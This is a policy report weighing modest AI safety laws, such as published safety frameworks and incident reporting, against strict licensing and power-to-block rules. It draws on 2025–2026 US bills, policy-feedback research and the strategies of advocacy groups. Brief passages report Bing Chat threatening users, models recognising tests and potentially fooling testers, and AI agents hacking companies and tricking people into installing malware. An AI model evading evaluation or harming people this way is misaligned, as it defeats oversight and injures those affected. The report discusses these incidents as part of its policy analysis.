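# Modest and Lasting or Strict and Reversible: Choosing Which AI Safety Rules to Back

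## The choice between modest and strict AI rules

AI safety rules are laws meant to prevent advanced AI from causing disasters, such as a biological attack planned with a model's help or a system that its operators can no longer control. Most apply to frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable models. Statutes usually identify these companies by computing power and revenue. Some rules require a company to publish its safety plans and report accidents, while others would let a government refuse permission to release a model. People who campaign for these laws have limited time, money and political capital, so they have to decide which kind to prioritize.

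Two American measures illustrate the choice. California's Senate Bill 53, which became law in September 2025, was the first state statute specifically about frontier AI safety, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. It requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework (bill digest, CalMatters). Each company largely decides what goes into its framework, though violations of the statute carry civil penalties, as AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) notes. The MONITOR Act, a federal bill that Senator Adam Schiff introduced on December 3, 2026, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as a full licensing regime that would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does.

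Suppose a small advocacy group can mount one serious campaign before the critical period, the time when AI systems first become able to cause the disaster that the rules are meant to prevent. The expected benefit of a rule is roughly the chance that it passes, times the chance that it still works when the critical period arrives, times the harm it would then prevent. A strict rule requiring approval before release would prevent more harm than a modest rule requiring a published plan, since a plan cannot by itself keep a dangerous model off the market. Campaigners who favour modest rules believe the strict rule is so much less likely to pass and last that its expected benefit is smaller. For example, if the strict rule would prevent five times as much harm, its expected benefit is still smaller when its combined chance of passing and lasting is less than a fifth of the modest rule's. This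 calculation leaves out the possibility that passing either rule changes the odds for the other.

### Stringency and durability

A rule's stringency is how much it forces a company to change what it would otherwise do. This depends on the company's existing practices as well as the rule's text, so a duty to publish a safety plan has very little stringency for a developer that already publishes one. Modest rules, such as published safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection, require companies to disclose information but not to change how they develop or release AI. Strict rules can stop or alter development or release through binding standards, liability, licensing or a power to block.

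Durability is how long a rule stays in force with its effect intact. In *Durable climate policies for turbulent times*, Jordan and Moore define a durable policy as one that endures and stays influential. They report that policy scholars usually expect such a policy to last at least one electoral cycle and ideally two, which Jordan and Moore consider far too short for climate change. For AI, the natural test is whether a rule lasts through the critical period, though nobody can date that period with confidence.

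A rule can fail that test through repeal, delay, dilution or non-enforcement. Delay leaves the law on the books but keeps its duties from taking effect. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) cites the American cyber incident reporting law of 2022, which four years after passage still had no settled definition of the incidents companies must report. Dilution by amendment weakens the law, for instance by exempting more companies or lowering a standard. Under non-enforcement, nobody applies the law because the agency lacks staff, expertise or will. The institute saw this danger in a proposal to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body, evaluate every frontier model before release. Developers could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, so the requirement would hold only for as many models as CAISI could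 evaluate in time.

Repeals leave a clear record, but the other three kinds of failure often do not, so a count of repealed laws will understate how often rules fail. For example, Jordan and Moore cite a British parliamentary committee that found ten key areas in which decarbonisation policies had been delayed, cut back or otherwise damaged. They also warn of "drift", in which a policy stays the same but becomes less effective as circumstances change. An AI law that identifies dangerous models by a fixed amount of computing power would be vulnerable to drift if developers learned to build equally capable models with less.

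However, some policies may endure because they are so ineffectual that no one bothers to oppose them, an observation Jordan and Moore pass on in *The Quest for Durability*, the opening chapter of their book on European climate policy. If nobody attacks a disclosure law for ten years, we can't tell from its age alone whether it has won acceptance or simply doesn't matter to anyone.

### A ladder of five steps

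Rules for frontier developers can be arranged by roughly how much they demand:

1. Disclosure: the developer writes down how it will assess and limit catastrophic risks, and publishes the document.
2. Incident reporting: the developer tells a public authority when something has gone dangerously wrong.
3. Outside audit: the developer gives an independent examiner enough access to check whether it does what it says.
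4. Binding standards or liability: the developer meets safety requirements that the government sets, or pays for the harm its models do.
5. Power to block a model: the developer holds back or withdraws a model when the government says no.

Enacted American AI law is mostly modest. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the California, New York and Illinois statutes centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Many advocates want much stricter rules. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition of other groups wrote to Senate leaders that transparency would keep falling short without binding federal standards. They also asked for mandatory independent audits. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) argued for mandatory vetting to determine whether a model is safe to release.

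How strict an audit is depends on what the auditor checks, though advocates tend to group all audits with the strict rules. If the auditor checks only whether a company follows a plan it wrote for itself, the company can make the plan easy to follow. If the plan has to meet public minimum requirements, the audit starts to work like a standard. The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, took the second approach. *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, describes an annual compliance audit of a framework that must meet minimum requirements, with a redacted report for the public.

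The order is also inexact. Liability with a low cap on damages could cost a company less than a thorough audit. The CAISI proposal, which includes a compulsory test but no veto, falls somewhere between the third and fifth steps. A single bill can also include several steps. The July FRONTIER Act combined transparency, audits, incident reports and an emergency power, though *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, still classed it as mainly a visibility bill. So the practical choice is often which provisions to insist on when negotiators start cutting.

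### Why strictness might cost durability

The usual argument for a trade-off between strictness and durability is that a strict AI rule puts large costs on a few companies, while its benefit, a lower chance of catastrophe, is spread across everyone. Each company has good reason to hire lobbyists, fund candidates and go to court, and because there are so few of them, they can coordinate easily. No single citizen gains enough to spend much effort defending the rule, and its benefit is hard to see when it works. Making the rule stricter raises the cost to each company while the gain to each citizen stays small, so opposition should grow faster than support.

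Opposition should also persist after the vote. *The Quest for Durability* draws on older work on regulation to argue that rules imposing concentrated costs on small groups are less likely to pass, and that those that do pass are more likely to provoke opposition that later weakens them. Rules on frontier AI fit this description well. A statement of support for the FRONTIER Act, included in the July release on Capitol Releases, praised the bill for covering only "the handful of companies" at the front.

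The logic is plausible, but some of the facts sit badly with it. Industry resistance begins on the lowest step. While California's disclosure bill was pending, a vice president of the Software & Information Industry Association called it "overly prescriptive and burdensome", according to Route Fifty's *California, New York could become first states to enact laws* (2025). If companies fight publication in much the same language they would use against licensing, then modesty buys less peace than its supporters hope. (It may still buy votes, and SB 53 did pass.)

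Narrow targeting might also help a strict rule. *When Effect Becomes Cause* (Pierson, 1993) cites the political scientist David Vogel's account of American regulation in the early 1970s. In his account, statutes that applied across many industries made executives aware of their common interests and strengthened groups such as the Business Roundtable and the Chamber of Commerce. A law that covers only a handful of AI developers gives a bank or a carmaker less reason to oppose it, unless the company fears losing access to the models.

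Strict rules can also build their own support. One of the ways Jordan and Moore list to make a policy last is to force companies to make investments they can't recover. A company that has paid for secure data centres and a testing department has some reason to want its rivals to pay for the same things. A rule that only requires companies to post a document online gives them hardly any such reason.

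The trade-off is therefore a hypothesis that rules higher on the ladder will fail more often, by any of the four routes, than lower ones passed in similar conditions. Researchers can test it against the record of AI law and the longer records of climate, health and environmental disclosure policy.

### Policy feedback

Once passed, a rule creates supporters or opponents who help determine whether it lasts. Political scientists call this policy feedback. The idea goes back to E. E. Schattschneider's 1935 study of American tariffs, which concluded that "new policies create a new politics". Industries that could not survive without the tariff fought to keep it. The losers adapted, ran out of means to fight it, or went out of business.

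Pierson gave the idea its modern form by separating two mechanisms. In the first, a policy hands out resources and incentives. One example, which he takes from the sociologist Theda Skocpol, is American Civil War pensions. Veterans organised to demand better pensions largely after Congress had first made them more generous. In the second, interpretive mechanism, a policy supplies information that changes how people understand a problem and whom they hold responsible for it. A rule's defenders are the groups that gain from it or depend on it and will resist its removal. Audit firms could become defenders of an AI audit requirement through the first mechanism. Incident reports would have to work mainly through the second, by showing voters and legislators dangers they had not known about.

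Much of the evidence for policy feedback comes from programmes that pay people money, such as pensions, but AI safety rules pay almost nobody. Researchers have also tended to start with policies that had survived and trace their history backwards, as Jordan and Moore complain, which makes survival look more common than it is. Galvin and Thurston, in *The Democrats’ Misplaced Faith in Policy Feedback*, stress that laws do not automatically produce the constituencies that would protect them, and some laws never take hold.

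A policy can also erode its own support. Jacobs and Weaver (2010), in *Policy Feedback and Policy Change*, argued that this negative feedback is likely to be very common. In later work they called such policies self-undermining and described three ways it happens: organised interests suffer losses they did not foresee, politicians play on voters' fear of losing something, or new alternatives to the policy appear. A licensing law could lose support in the first way if reviews took much longer than developers expected. A disclosure law could also lose support if the published plans prevented no accidents and people concluded that the whole approach was useless.

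Jordan and Moore count an early reaction to a law as feedback only once it has affected the law itself, and they cite a common view that researchers need at least ten years to observe this cycle. SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Eleven months of evidence on AI rules can show little more than first reactions, so this report relies heavily on evidence from older policy fields.

### Ratchet, lock-in and preemption

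The choice of a first law may affect later laws through feedback. When that feedback works as a ratchet, each rule makes it easier to pass a stricter one and harder to retreat. Climate scholars have recommended starting with small adjustments to existing instruments, letting supporters gather, and then tightening the rules. Jordan and Moore contrast this with economists' standard advice, which is to establish long-term goals and independent agencies first and choose the instruments afterwards.

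The corresponding fear is lock-in, where a weak rule becomes the settled standard and makes a stronger one harder to pass than if legislators had enacted nothing. Pierson uses the term more broadly, for any policy that people have arranged their lives around. His main example is Social Security, the American public pension, in which each working generation pays for the retirement of the one before. Workers who switched to private accounts would have had to pay for both their parents' retirement and their own, so the Reagan administration could not privatise the system on a large scale. Pierson's conditions for lock-in include high set-up costs, skills that improve with use, and the advantage of doing what everyone else does. A weak AI standard could meet all of these once companies, auditors and regulators had built their routines around it.

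Both ideas were part of the debate in Washington in 2026. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) warned that a draft the AI developer Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers could forestall stronger regulation later. The Institute for Law & AI thought Congress should reject a different bipartisan draft as written, but that a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

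Preemption occurs when a federal law overrides state law. A federal ceiling forbids states to pass stricter rules, while a floor allows them to. Either can accompany a federal law of any strictness. A Senate draft of September 2026 would have let the government block unsafe models and also overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The three main federal bills of early December, however, all leave stronger state laws alone. A ceiling can also be temporary, like the three-year one reported in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). For an advocate of strict rules, the worst combination is a modest federal law with a permanent ceiling, because only Congress could then pass anything stronger.

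## The case for passing modest rules first

Four arguments support passing modest rules first. The people who make them disagree about how much regulation AI will eventually need, but they can still back the same bill.

### Taking the bill on offer

By June 2025, New York's legislature had passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, but the governor had not yet signed it. The bill would require developers that spend at least $100 million on training to publish a safety protocol and take "appropriate" precautions against "unreasonable" risks of a disaster that kills over 100 people or does over $1 billion in damage. In *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand*, Salib (2025) found it puzzling that several writers who feared such disasters and wanted targeted laws against them kept opposing the ones legislators wrote.

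Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, was answering three critics. Kevin Frazier objected that RAISE's fines might be too small for large companies and too large for small ones, that the state attorney general would lack resources, that key terms were vague, and that there might be too few auditors. Dean Ball and Alan Rozenshtein objected on mostly similar grounds to SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. All three preferred a uniform federal regime and supported a ban on state AI laws.

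Salib accepted much of this criticism but thought it would apply to any bill. All laws contain some vague terms, all regulators are short of staff, and the same fine hurts a startup more than a large company. These objections therefore justify rejecting RAISE only if the critic can describe a better bill and has reason to think Congress will pass it. Salib saw little sign of either. He considered the average AI bill much worse than RAISE, which spared small developers, barred private lawsuits and let companies choose their own safeguards. He also thought a federal law was unlikely for years because the Trump administration opposed safety regulation. If state laws did multiply and conflict, Congress could still override them then.

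Salib considers the better bill so unlikely to pass that its extra benefit adds little to its expected benefit. Events have mostly gone the way he expected. As of early December 2026, Congress has enacted none of the major frontier AI bills before it. He also predicted that other states could copy a good first law, and MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as nearly identical in their definitions, requirements and enforcement. SB 1047 also fits his argument, because after the veto California went a year without a frontier safety law and then enacted the milder SB 53.

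But this argument supports taking whatever can pass, which isn't always modest. The version of RAISE that Salib defended would also have barred the release of models posing certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), which puts it among the stricter proposals. The bill was scaled back before it became law. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) reports that the bill's audit requirement disappeared during months of negotiation under heavy industry influence. If a strict bill had the votes, Salib's reasoning would support passing it.

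### Rules that produce evidence

In the month he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom asked three academics to lead a study of how California should govern advanced AI. The resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) took no position on any bill. It counted modelling, simulation and historical comparison as evidence, along with harms that have already happened. Because all of this evidence was still thin, it recommended "evidence-generating policy", meaning rules that produce the information later rules will need. The main ones were public disclosure, whistleblower protection, outside evaluation, and a system for reporting harms after a model's release. Harm reports, for instance, could show which problems existing agencies can already handle and where they need new powers. Senator Scott Wiener's office presented SB 53 as enacting the group's recommendations.

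*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, written in February 2025, argues more combatively for a similar conclusion. It distinguishes substantive regulation, such as banning a food ingredient, from process regulation, such as requiring nutrition labels. Limited knowledge can be a fair reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to require labels sooner. The post lists fifteen process measures that governments could adopt without first agreeing on which AI risks are real. For example, developers would register frontier models with the government and document their computing power, security and shutdown procedures. They would also commission independent risk assessments and report serious incidents.

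Much of the post warns about calls to wait for more evidence. Companies hold most of the relevant information and choose what to release. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report on the cause. A clean record can also mislead, as nine successful launches did before the Challenger space shuttle exploded in 1986. The tobacco and fossil fuel industries spent decades demanding more proof to delay regulation. Someone who opposes strict rules for lack of evidence, and also opposes the disclosure rules that would supply it, can keep citing that lack indefinitely.

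The post criticised, among others, a 2024 article by seventeen researchers, which argued that "highly committal" policy should have to meet a high standard of evidence. Rishi Bommasani, the article's first author, later became a lead writer of the California report. So people who disagreed sharply about how much proof a strict rule needs still recommended many of the same disclosure measures, which counts in those measures' favour.

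Disclosure might also change behaviour directly. Lawyers often advise companies not to write down dangers, because an opposing lawyer can use the documents in court. A legal duty to document risks removes that option, and under the proposal in *Pitfalls*, courts could compare a defendant's records with its peers'. That would give companies some reason to take precautions at least as good as their rivals'.

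How much legislators learn depends on what companies have to disclose. Safety frameworks may teach them little, because developers largely write their own and the large developers were already publishing similar documents voluntarily. Incident reports and outside assessments are more likely to contain something new, so the argument from learning is stronger for rules that require them.

### Building the capacity to regulate

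In *Radical Optionality* (2026), Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI want governments to prepare to regulate AI before they regulate it heavily. They assume that AI could transform society as much as the industrial revolution did, possibly within ten years, and that nobody knows what such systems will be able to do or how best to govern them. They also assume that a technology of such military importance will need some government oversight, and that the institutions to provide it take years to build.

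They conclude that governments should avoid heavy rules for now and spend almost without limit on getting ready. Even a measure with a 95% chance of achieving nothing would, in their view, be worth the money. They object to strict early rules because governments predict technology badly and then struggle to change course. For example, Congress regulated home taping in 1992, and the personal computer made the law mostly obsolete almost immediately.

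They propose that governments should:

- require developers to publish non-sensitive safety information and to send more detailed reports to a federal agency in confidence
- follow this with audits of whether a company's safety plan is adequate and whether the company keeps to it
- protect employees who report serious dangers, even when nobody has broken a law
- share test results with close allies, and make clear that developers can share safety information without breaching antitrust law
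- let an agency define "frontier model" and update the definition, and write some rules so that they apply only after a specified trigger
- put CAISI on a statutory footing with more money, and subsidise independent evaluators
- set voluntary security standards against the theft of models, perhaps as a condition of federal contracts
- hire more AI experts than current duties require, possibly with a reserve corps for emergencies
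- override state laws only narrowly, and only after settling the federal approach

The audits go beyond what this report calls a modest rule, and Winter and Bullock concede that the audits are not quite as light as the rest. They deliberately leave out emergency powers because they think an executive could abuse them. They point to the Department of War's dispute with Anthropic, in which the government appeared to use such powers to punish the company for its position in a contract negotiation.

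They also argue that people who want much stricter rules, such as a treaty banning frontier development, should back these modest measures too, because the measures can pass and such a treaty cannot in the near future. They accept that preparation will stop being enough if transformative AI is imminent and serious dangers are appearing, but they don't say how anyone would recognise that moment.

One of Winter and Bullock's examples seems to count against the claim that modest rules last. The Biden administration proposed that developers of the most advanced systems report safety test results and security measures to the Commerce Department. They estimate that this would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months, and the companies did not object to the basic idea. Officials still abandoned the proposal after President Trump revoked the executive order behind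 it. The proposal relied on that order and on a disputed use of a Korean War-era defence statute, so its weak legal basis may have mattered more than its light burden.

### Rules for a technology that keeps changing

John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued in an October 2026 report that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up.

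SB 1047 shows how quickly a fixed rule can become outdated. It would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months of the veto, as Winter and Bullock point out, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of the model it was built on. Correcting the threshold would have taken a new bill. A statute that prescribed particular tests or safeguards could become outdated just as quickly, whereas a disclosure law lets developers revise their own plans as their models change.

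Disclosure solves only part of this problem, because the law still has to define whom it covers. SB 53 does this with a fixed threshold of computing power. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) explains that a broad definition burdens fairly harmless models, while a narrow one misses dangerous ones.

A strict rule doesn't have to be detailed. RAISE's duty to take "appropriate" precautions didn't name any particular safeguard, and Salib thought broad standards had some advantages as long as nobody knows which precautions work best. An agency that approves models before release could update its tests without a new statute. So Bailey's argument is much stronger against writing technical details into law than against strictness itself.

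### What the developers want

Anthropic was the most prominent developer to ask for disclosure rules. In June 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged Congress to write transparency rules instead of freezing state AI law for ten years, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. That September the company endorsed SB 53 while major technology trade groups lobbied against it. Anthropic would have preferred a federal law but said AI progress "won't wait for consensus in Washington", as quoted in OODA Loop's *Anthropic endorses California’s AI safety bill, SB 53*.

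In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explained that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic expected serious risks but could not tell what form they would take or how best to test for them. A detailed law might therefore have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers, while disclosure rules would provide evidence for a better-aimed law later. Amodei also acknowledged a political limit, writing that such measures "have felt like all that was possible".

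The same essay declared that stage over. Amodei now wanted compulsory outside testing of powerful models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government would be able to block a model that failed. The main evidence he gave for the change was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking abilities had alarmed the security world. That evidence came from building and testing a model, and apparently owed little to disclosure laws, the first of which had been in force for only five months. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further and called for slower gains in capability. (Hashim's criticism of the draft bill that Anthropic circulated is a reminder that a company's essays and its lobbying can differ.)

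OpenAI has backed disclosure too. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, it endorsed the Illinois law even though that law adds annual outside audits. It also described the three states' shared framework as the basis for a de facto national standard.

These companies have a lot to gain. A single standard is cheaper to follow than many, and supporting a mild law may ease the pressure on legislators to pass a harsher one. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was leading the AI race and preparing to go public, and questioned whether the industry should police itself. Amodei has acknowledged the accusation of regulatory capture, in which a company shapes rules to suit itself. A self-interested argument can still be right, but a developer's endorsement is better evidence that a law can pass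 than that it will improve safety.

### A first step or the end point

Amodei supported disclosure as a step towards stricter law. Georgetown's Massive Data Institute takes a similar view and wants California's disclosure laws to become "a concrete beginning, rather than a ceiling". Winter and Bullock leave open whether stricter rules should follow, since they think such rules might never be needed. Salib is sceptical of most AI regulation and defended RAISE on its merits, without presenting it as the first of a series of laws.

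Others would be content with modest rules alone. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed the prospect of light federal rules that address the core concerns. He thought the threat of a presidential veto ruled out anything heavier. A month earlier, in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, he had insisted that a federal framework must override state law.

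People who see disclosure requirements as a first step and people who see them as the end point can vote for the same requirements and then split over preemption. A permanent ban on stricter rules would defeat much of the purpose for the first group, but it is much of the attraction for the second. A campaigner looking for allies could learn more from a group's position on preemption than from its support for transparency.

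### What the case has to assume

People who want to stop at modest rules have to assume that disclosure, existing law and the companies' own caution will be enough to prevent a disaster. That is a large assumption, but they could well be right if the most capable models turn out to be less dangerous than campaigners fear.

People who back a modest law as a first step have to assume more. The disclosures must reveal something legislators didn't know, and officials must be able to understand it. The first law must survive without blocking the second. Then a legislature must pass the second law before the critical period. Suppose, for illustration, that each of these four steps has a 70% chance of happening, given the ones before it. The chance of all four is then about 24%. That could still be the better bet, because a modest law does some good even if the sequence fails, and a strict bill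 might have much worse odds today. But campaigners should compare the strict bill with the whole sequence, not only with the modest bill's chance of passing.

They also have to assume that holding out would not make a stronger bill feasible. That was easier to believe in June 2025, when Salib was writing, than in December 2026, when three major federal proposals in circulation would each let the government block dangerous models. Those proposals may not pass, but Salib's premise that nothing better is available now needs to be checked bill by bill.

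The hardest assumption to defend is that there will be time to pass a second law. Salib called four years "an eternity in the world of AI" and took this as a reason to accept the law available now, but it also means there may be no time for another. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) describes how, in the meantime, the federal government might learn that a catastrophe was about to happen, perhaps from the disclosures the first law requires, and have no legal power to respond.

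## The case for pressing for strict rules now

Two groups of campaigners want to press for strict rules now. One fears that advanced AI could wipe out humanity and doubts that disclosure would do much to prevent it. The other worries mainly about the power AI companies already have, and thinks a weak law would help them keep it. The two groups largely agree about strategy but want different laws.

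### Campaigners who fear extinction

In *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, Michael Dickens (2026) argued for an international ban on superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people) until someone can prove it safe. Such a ban would need a great deal of political support, so Dickens also considered weaker laws and concluded that they could help a little in the meantime.

Dickens considers the safety frameworks that developers already publish far too weak, and expects companies to drop them when inconvenient. Companies might write emptier frameworks if a law made them follow the ones they publish. Incident reports help only if an incident happens, someone notices it, and there is still time to act. Whistleblower protection has no obvious drawback but adds only a little evidence. Dickens thinks tests for dangerous capabilities are more useful, although models increasingly recognise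 when they are being tested, and one clever enough to kill everyone could fool its testers. A law that forced companies to shut down a model after a bad result would no longer count as weak.

Dickens thinks time spent campaigning for weak laws would probably be better spent on stronger ones, because weak laws are unlikely to prevent extinction by themselves and superintelligence may arrive soon. Weak laws might still make strong ones easier to pass later, but Dickens found little evidence either way. The most rigorous study in the post, a 1983 review of experiments, found mixed results on whether people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one.

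The argument about lost effort can hold even if the strict bill will probably fail, because what matters is how much a campaign changes each bill's chances. Suppose a group could raise a modest bill's chance of passing from 60% to 65%, or a strict bill's from 3% to 4%. If both laws would last equally well and the strict one would prevent ten times as much harm, the strict campaign would prevent twice as much harm on average. But if it would raise the strict bill's chance by only a quarter of a percentage point, the modest campaign would prevent twice as much. Nobody can measure differences that small, so people who agree about the danger can easily disagree about which bill to back.

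Dickens also concedes that endorsing SB 53 or the RAISE Act took nothing away from a stronger bill, because none was competing with them. An organisation that spends most of its time on strict measures can therefore publicly support a weak one with little effort, and many did. This might confuse a few people who thought the group wanted a worldwide halt, but Dickens expects most to understand. The argument about lost effort is therefore a reason not to spend a whole campaign on a modest bill, but not a reason to oppose one. The concession was easier to make in June 2026 than in December, when a mild federal bill would have to compete with three stronger ones for Congress's attention.

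Several organisations with similar fears ask for far more than any American law requires. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, has drafted a treaty for the United States and China to sign first. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the treaty would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. By 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than ten times that amount, so the ban would stop frontier training altogether. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000, would have to move their chips into monitored facilities.

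ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* calls for a ban on deliberately developing superintelligence, a ban on dangerous abilities such as automated AI research, and a licensing system for other advanced AI. The group tells legislators plainly about the risk of extinction and asks them to take a public position. In a British pilot of less than three months, more than 20 parliamentarians did so, over a third of those it had briefed. That is a good response rate, but signing a statement is a much smaller commitment for a legislator than voting for a licensing law.

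PauseAI (2024) proposed an international agency that would approve large training runs and releases. In 2026 its chief executive, Maxime Fournes, wrote in a forum post that he wanted President Trump to negotiate a pause treaty with Xi Jinping, and wanted the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, to host a summit on one. PauseAI makes a single large demand partly for practical reasons. Da Rui and Fournes wrote in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* that a movement "cannot rally behind a carefully hedged portfolio of policy options". If they are right, a disclosure bill is a poor cause to organise volunteers around, whatever its merits as law.

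MIRI nevertheless suggests starting with modest steps toward its treaty. The two countries would first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, start tracking AI chips at home, and share limited information. Binding limits on training would come later. MIRI therefore accepts that governments may have to move gradually, but it wants campaigners to be open about the final goal from the start.

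### Critics of corporate power

In June 2025, Amodei proposed federal transparency rules. Three leaders of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, saw a danger in them. In *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) warned that weak regulation could be "as harmful as no regulation itself".

Advocates of strict rules argue that when public demand for regulation makes a law unavoidable, companies gain by helping to write a mild one and presenting it as the sensible middle ground. The companies can then say that the government regulates them, which makes their existing behaviour look legitimate, and carry on much as before. If the law also bars stricter state laws, the public could end up with less protection than if Congress had done nothing.

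Supporters of strict rules cite facial recognition as their main precedent. In 2019 many campaigners wanted to ban police from using it, and several technology companies began saying they supported regulation. Washington State later passed a law, backed by Microsoft, that provided for optional audits and consultation. The case shows that a company can support a weak law while campaigners are asking for a ban. It doesn't show that Washington would have passed the ban otherwise, which is harder to establish, as it is with any weak law.

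Brennan and her colleagues also point to OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, told Congress that regulation was "essential" and within fifteen months was lobbying against a minor safety provision in SB 1047. They conclude that a company's support for rules lasts only as long as the political mood that produced it.

However, they call disclosure necessary and urgent, and want it to cover the whole AI supply chain, especially the systems used in schools, workplaces and hospitals. They object to stopping at disclosure and to barring states from going further. A disclosure law that leaves states free to do more therefore avoids much of their criticism.

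The stricter rules AI Now wants would ban the worst uses of AI, require testing before and during use, limit the collection of personal data, and toughen antitrust enforcement. These overlap only partly with what ControlAI wants. A licence that only the richest companies could afford might reduce the risk of extinction while increasing the market concentration that AI Now opposes. The two groups can easily work together against federal preemption but may find it much harder to agree on the text of a bill.

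### Asking for more than you expect to get

Legislators often settle somewhere between what campaigners ask for and what an industry will accept. Campaigners who start by asking for disclosure rules may end up with weaker ones, while starting with licensing can make an outside audit look like a compromise.

The history of state AI law is consistent with this. RAISE lost its strictest provisions but still became law, and SB 53 followed the failure of SB 1047. A supporter of strict rules could argue that both states owe their modest laws to people who asked for more. But both might have passed modest laws sooner if the sponsors had proposed them first. Two cases are too few to show which explanation is right.

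The tactic also depends on the other side wanting a deal. Most developers were probably content with the year without a law that followed the SB 1047 veto. Legislators can also ignore a demand that is far from anything they would consider. Even so, an extreme demand from one group can help another, because a call for licensing sounds more moderate when someone else is calling for a worldwide halt. Da Rui and Fournes expect that the supporters they recruit for a pause will help any serious safety policy.

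### Preparing for a crisis

A common objection to a treaty like MIRI's is that governments don't want to sign one. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, concede that the political will does not yet exist. MIRI replies that political will for a policy is often absent until it suddenly appears, and that a crisis, a near miss or a surge of public support could produce it quickly.

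Politicians who want to respond to a disaster within weeks have little time to design a licensing system, so they are likely to use a bill that somebody has already written. If campaigners have drafted only disclosure bills, they may pass only a disclosure law. The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, worked largely on this theory. It drafted legislation and discussed it with congressional offices so that a bill would be ready if a crisis came, but it also urged Congress to pass the legislation immediately.

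The summer and autumn of 2026 offer a partial test, since they may have been a window for strict rules. After reports that AI agents had hacked real companies and tried to trick people into installing malicious software, the sponsors of the California, New York and Illinois laws called the behaviour alarming and a warning sign, and urged AI companies to slow down (Gounardes, Bores and colleagues, 2026, *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down*). Hashim and colleagues described how vague statements in Washington had turned into detailed bills by early December. The strictest, a draft called the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let CAISI limit how fast capabilities grow. It had one Republican backer. None of the bills had become law by then.

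Dickens warns campaigners not to count on a crisis that is frightening enough to change politics but mild enough to survive. Modest laws could also help, since incident reports and whistleblowers make a warning harder to miss. Because drafting a bill costs much less than campaigning for it, a group could keep a strict bill ready while it works to pass a modest one. Da Rui and Fournes would answer that organised supporters who can turn a crisis into votes must also exist beforehand, and that recruiting them takes much longer than drafting a bill.

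### What a repealed law could leave behind

A strict law might do some lasting good even if a later government repealed it. To run a licensing system, an agency has to hire people who can test models and develop methods for testing them, and companies have to build teams that can meet the agency's requirements. Repeal would end the legal requirements, but some of the staff, methods and habits would remain for the next government to use. A disclosure law would probably leave less behind, since an agency can collect documents without learning how to examine a model.

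The closest American example is President Biden's executive order on AI, although most of its requirements for developers concerned reporting. Trump revoked the order, but the federal testing institute that the Biden administration created alongside it survived under a new name, CAISI. Some supporters also credit the order with making safety testing more prominent inside AI companies.

The order may also have created opponents. Some safety advocates believe that by working through a Democratic president, they turned Republicans against an issue that had been fairly neutral. Others found Republican congressional staff still open to reducing catastrophic risks in 2025. In any case, experienced staff can't block a dangerous model without legal authority. A law repealed before the critical period helps only if what remains of it lets a government restore that authority in time.

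### Polls and political pressure

Supporters of strict rules often say that the public is already on their side. American polls in 2026 mostly agree, though they asked about different things:

- An AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults in late September asked about the pace of AI development in the United States. 64% thought it was too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, and 8% thought it was too slow, according to Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*.
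- A Bryson Gillette survey of 1,000 registered voters, also in September, defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including research, strategy and persuasion. 58% opposed companies building it, as Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reported.
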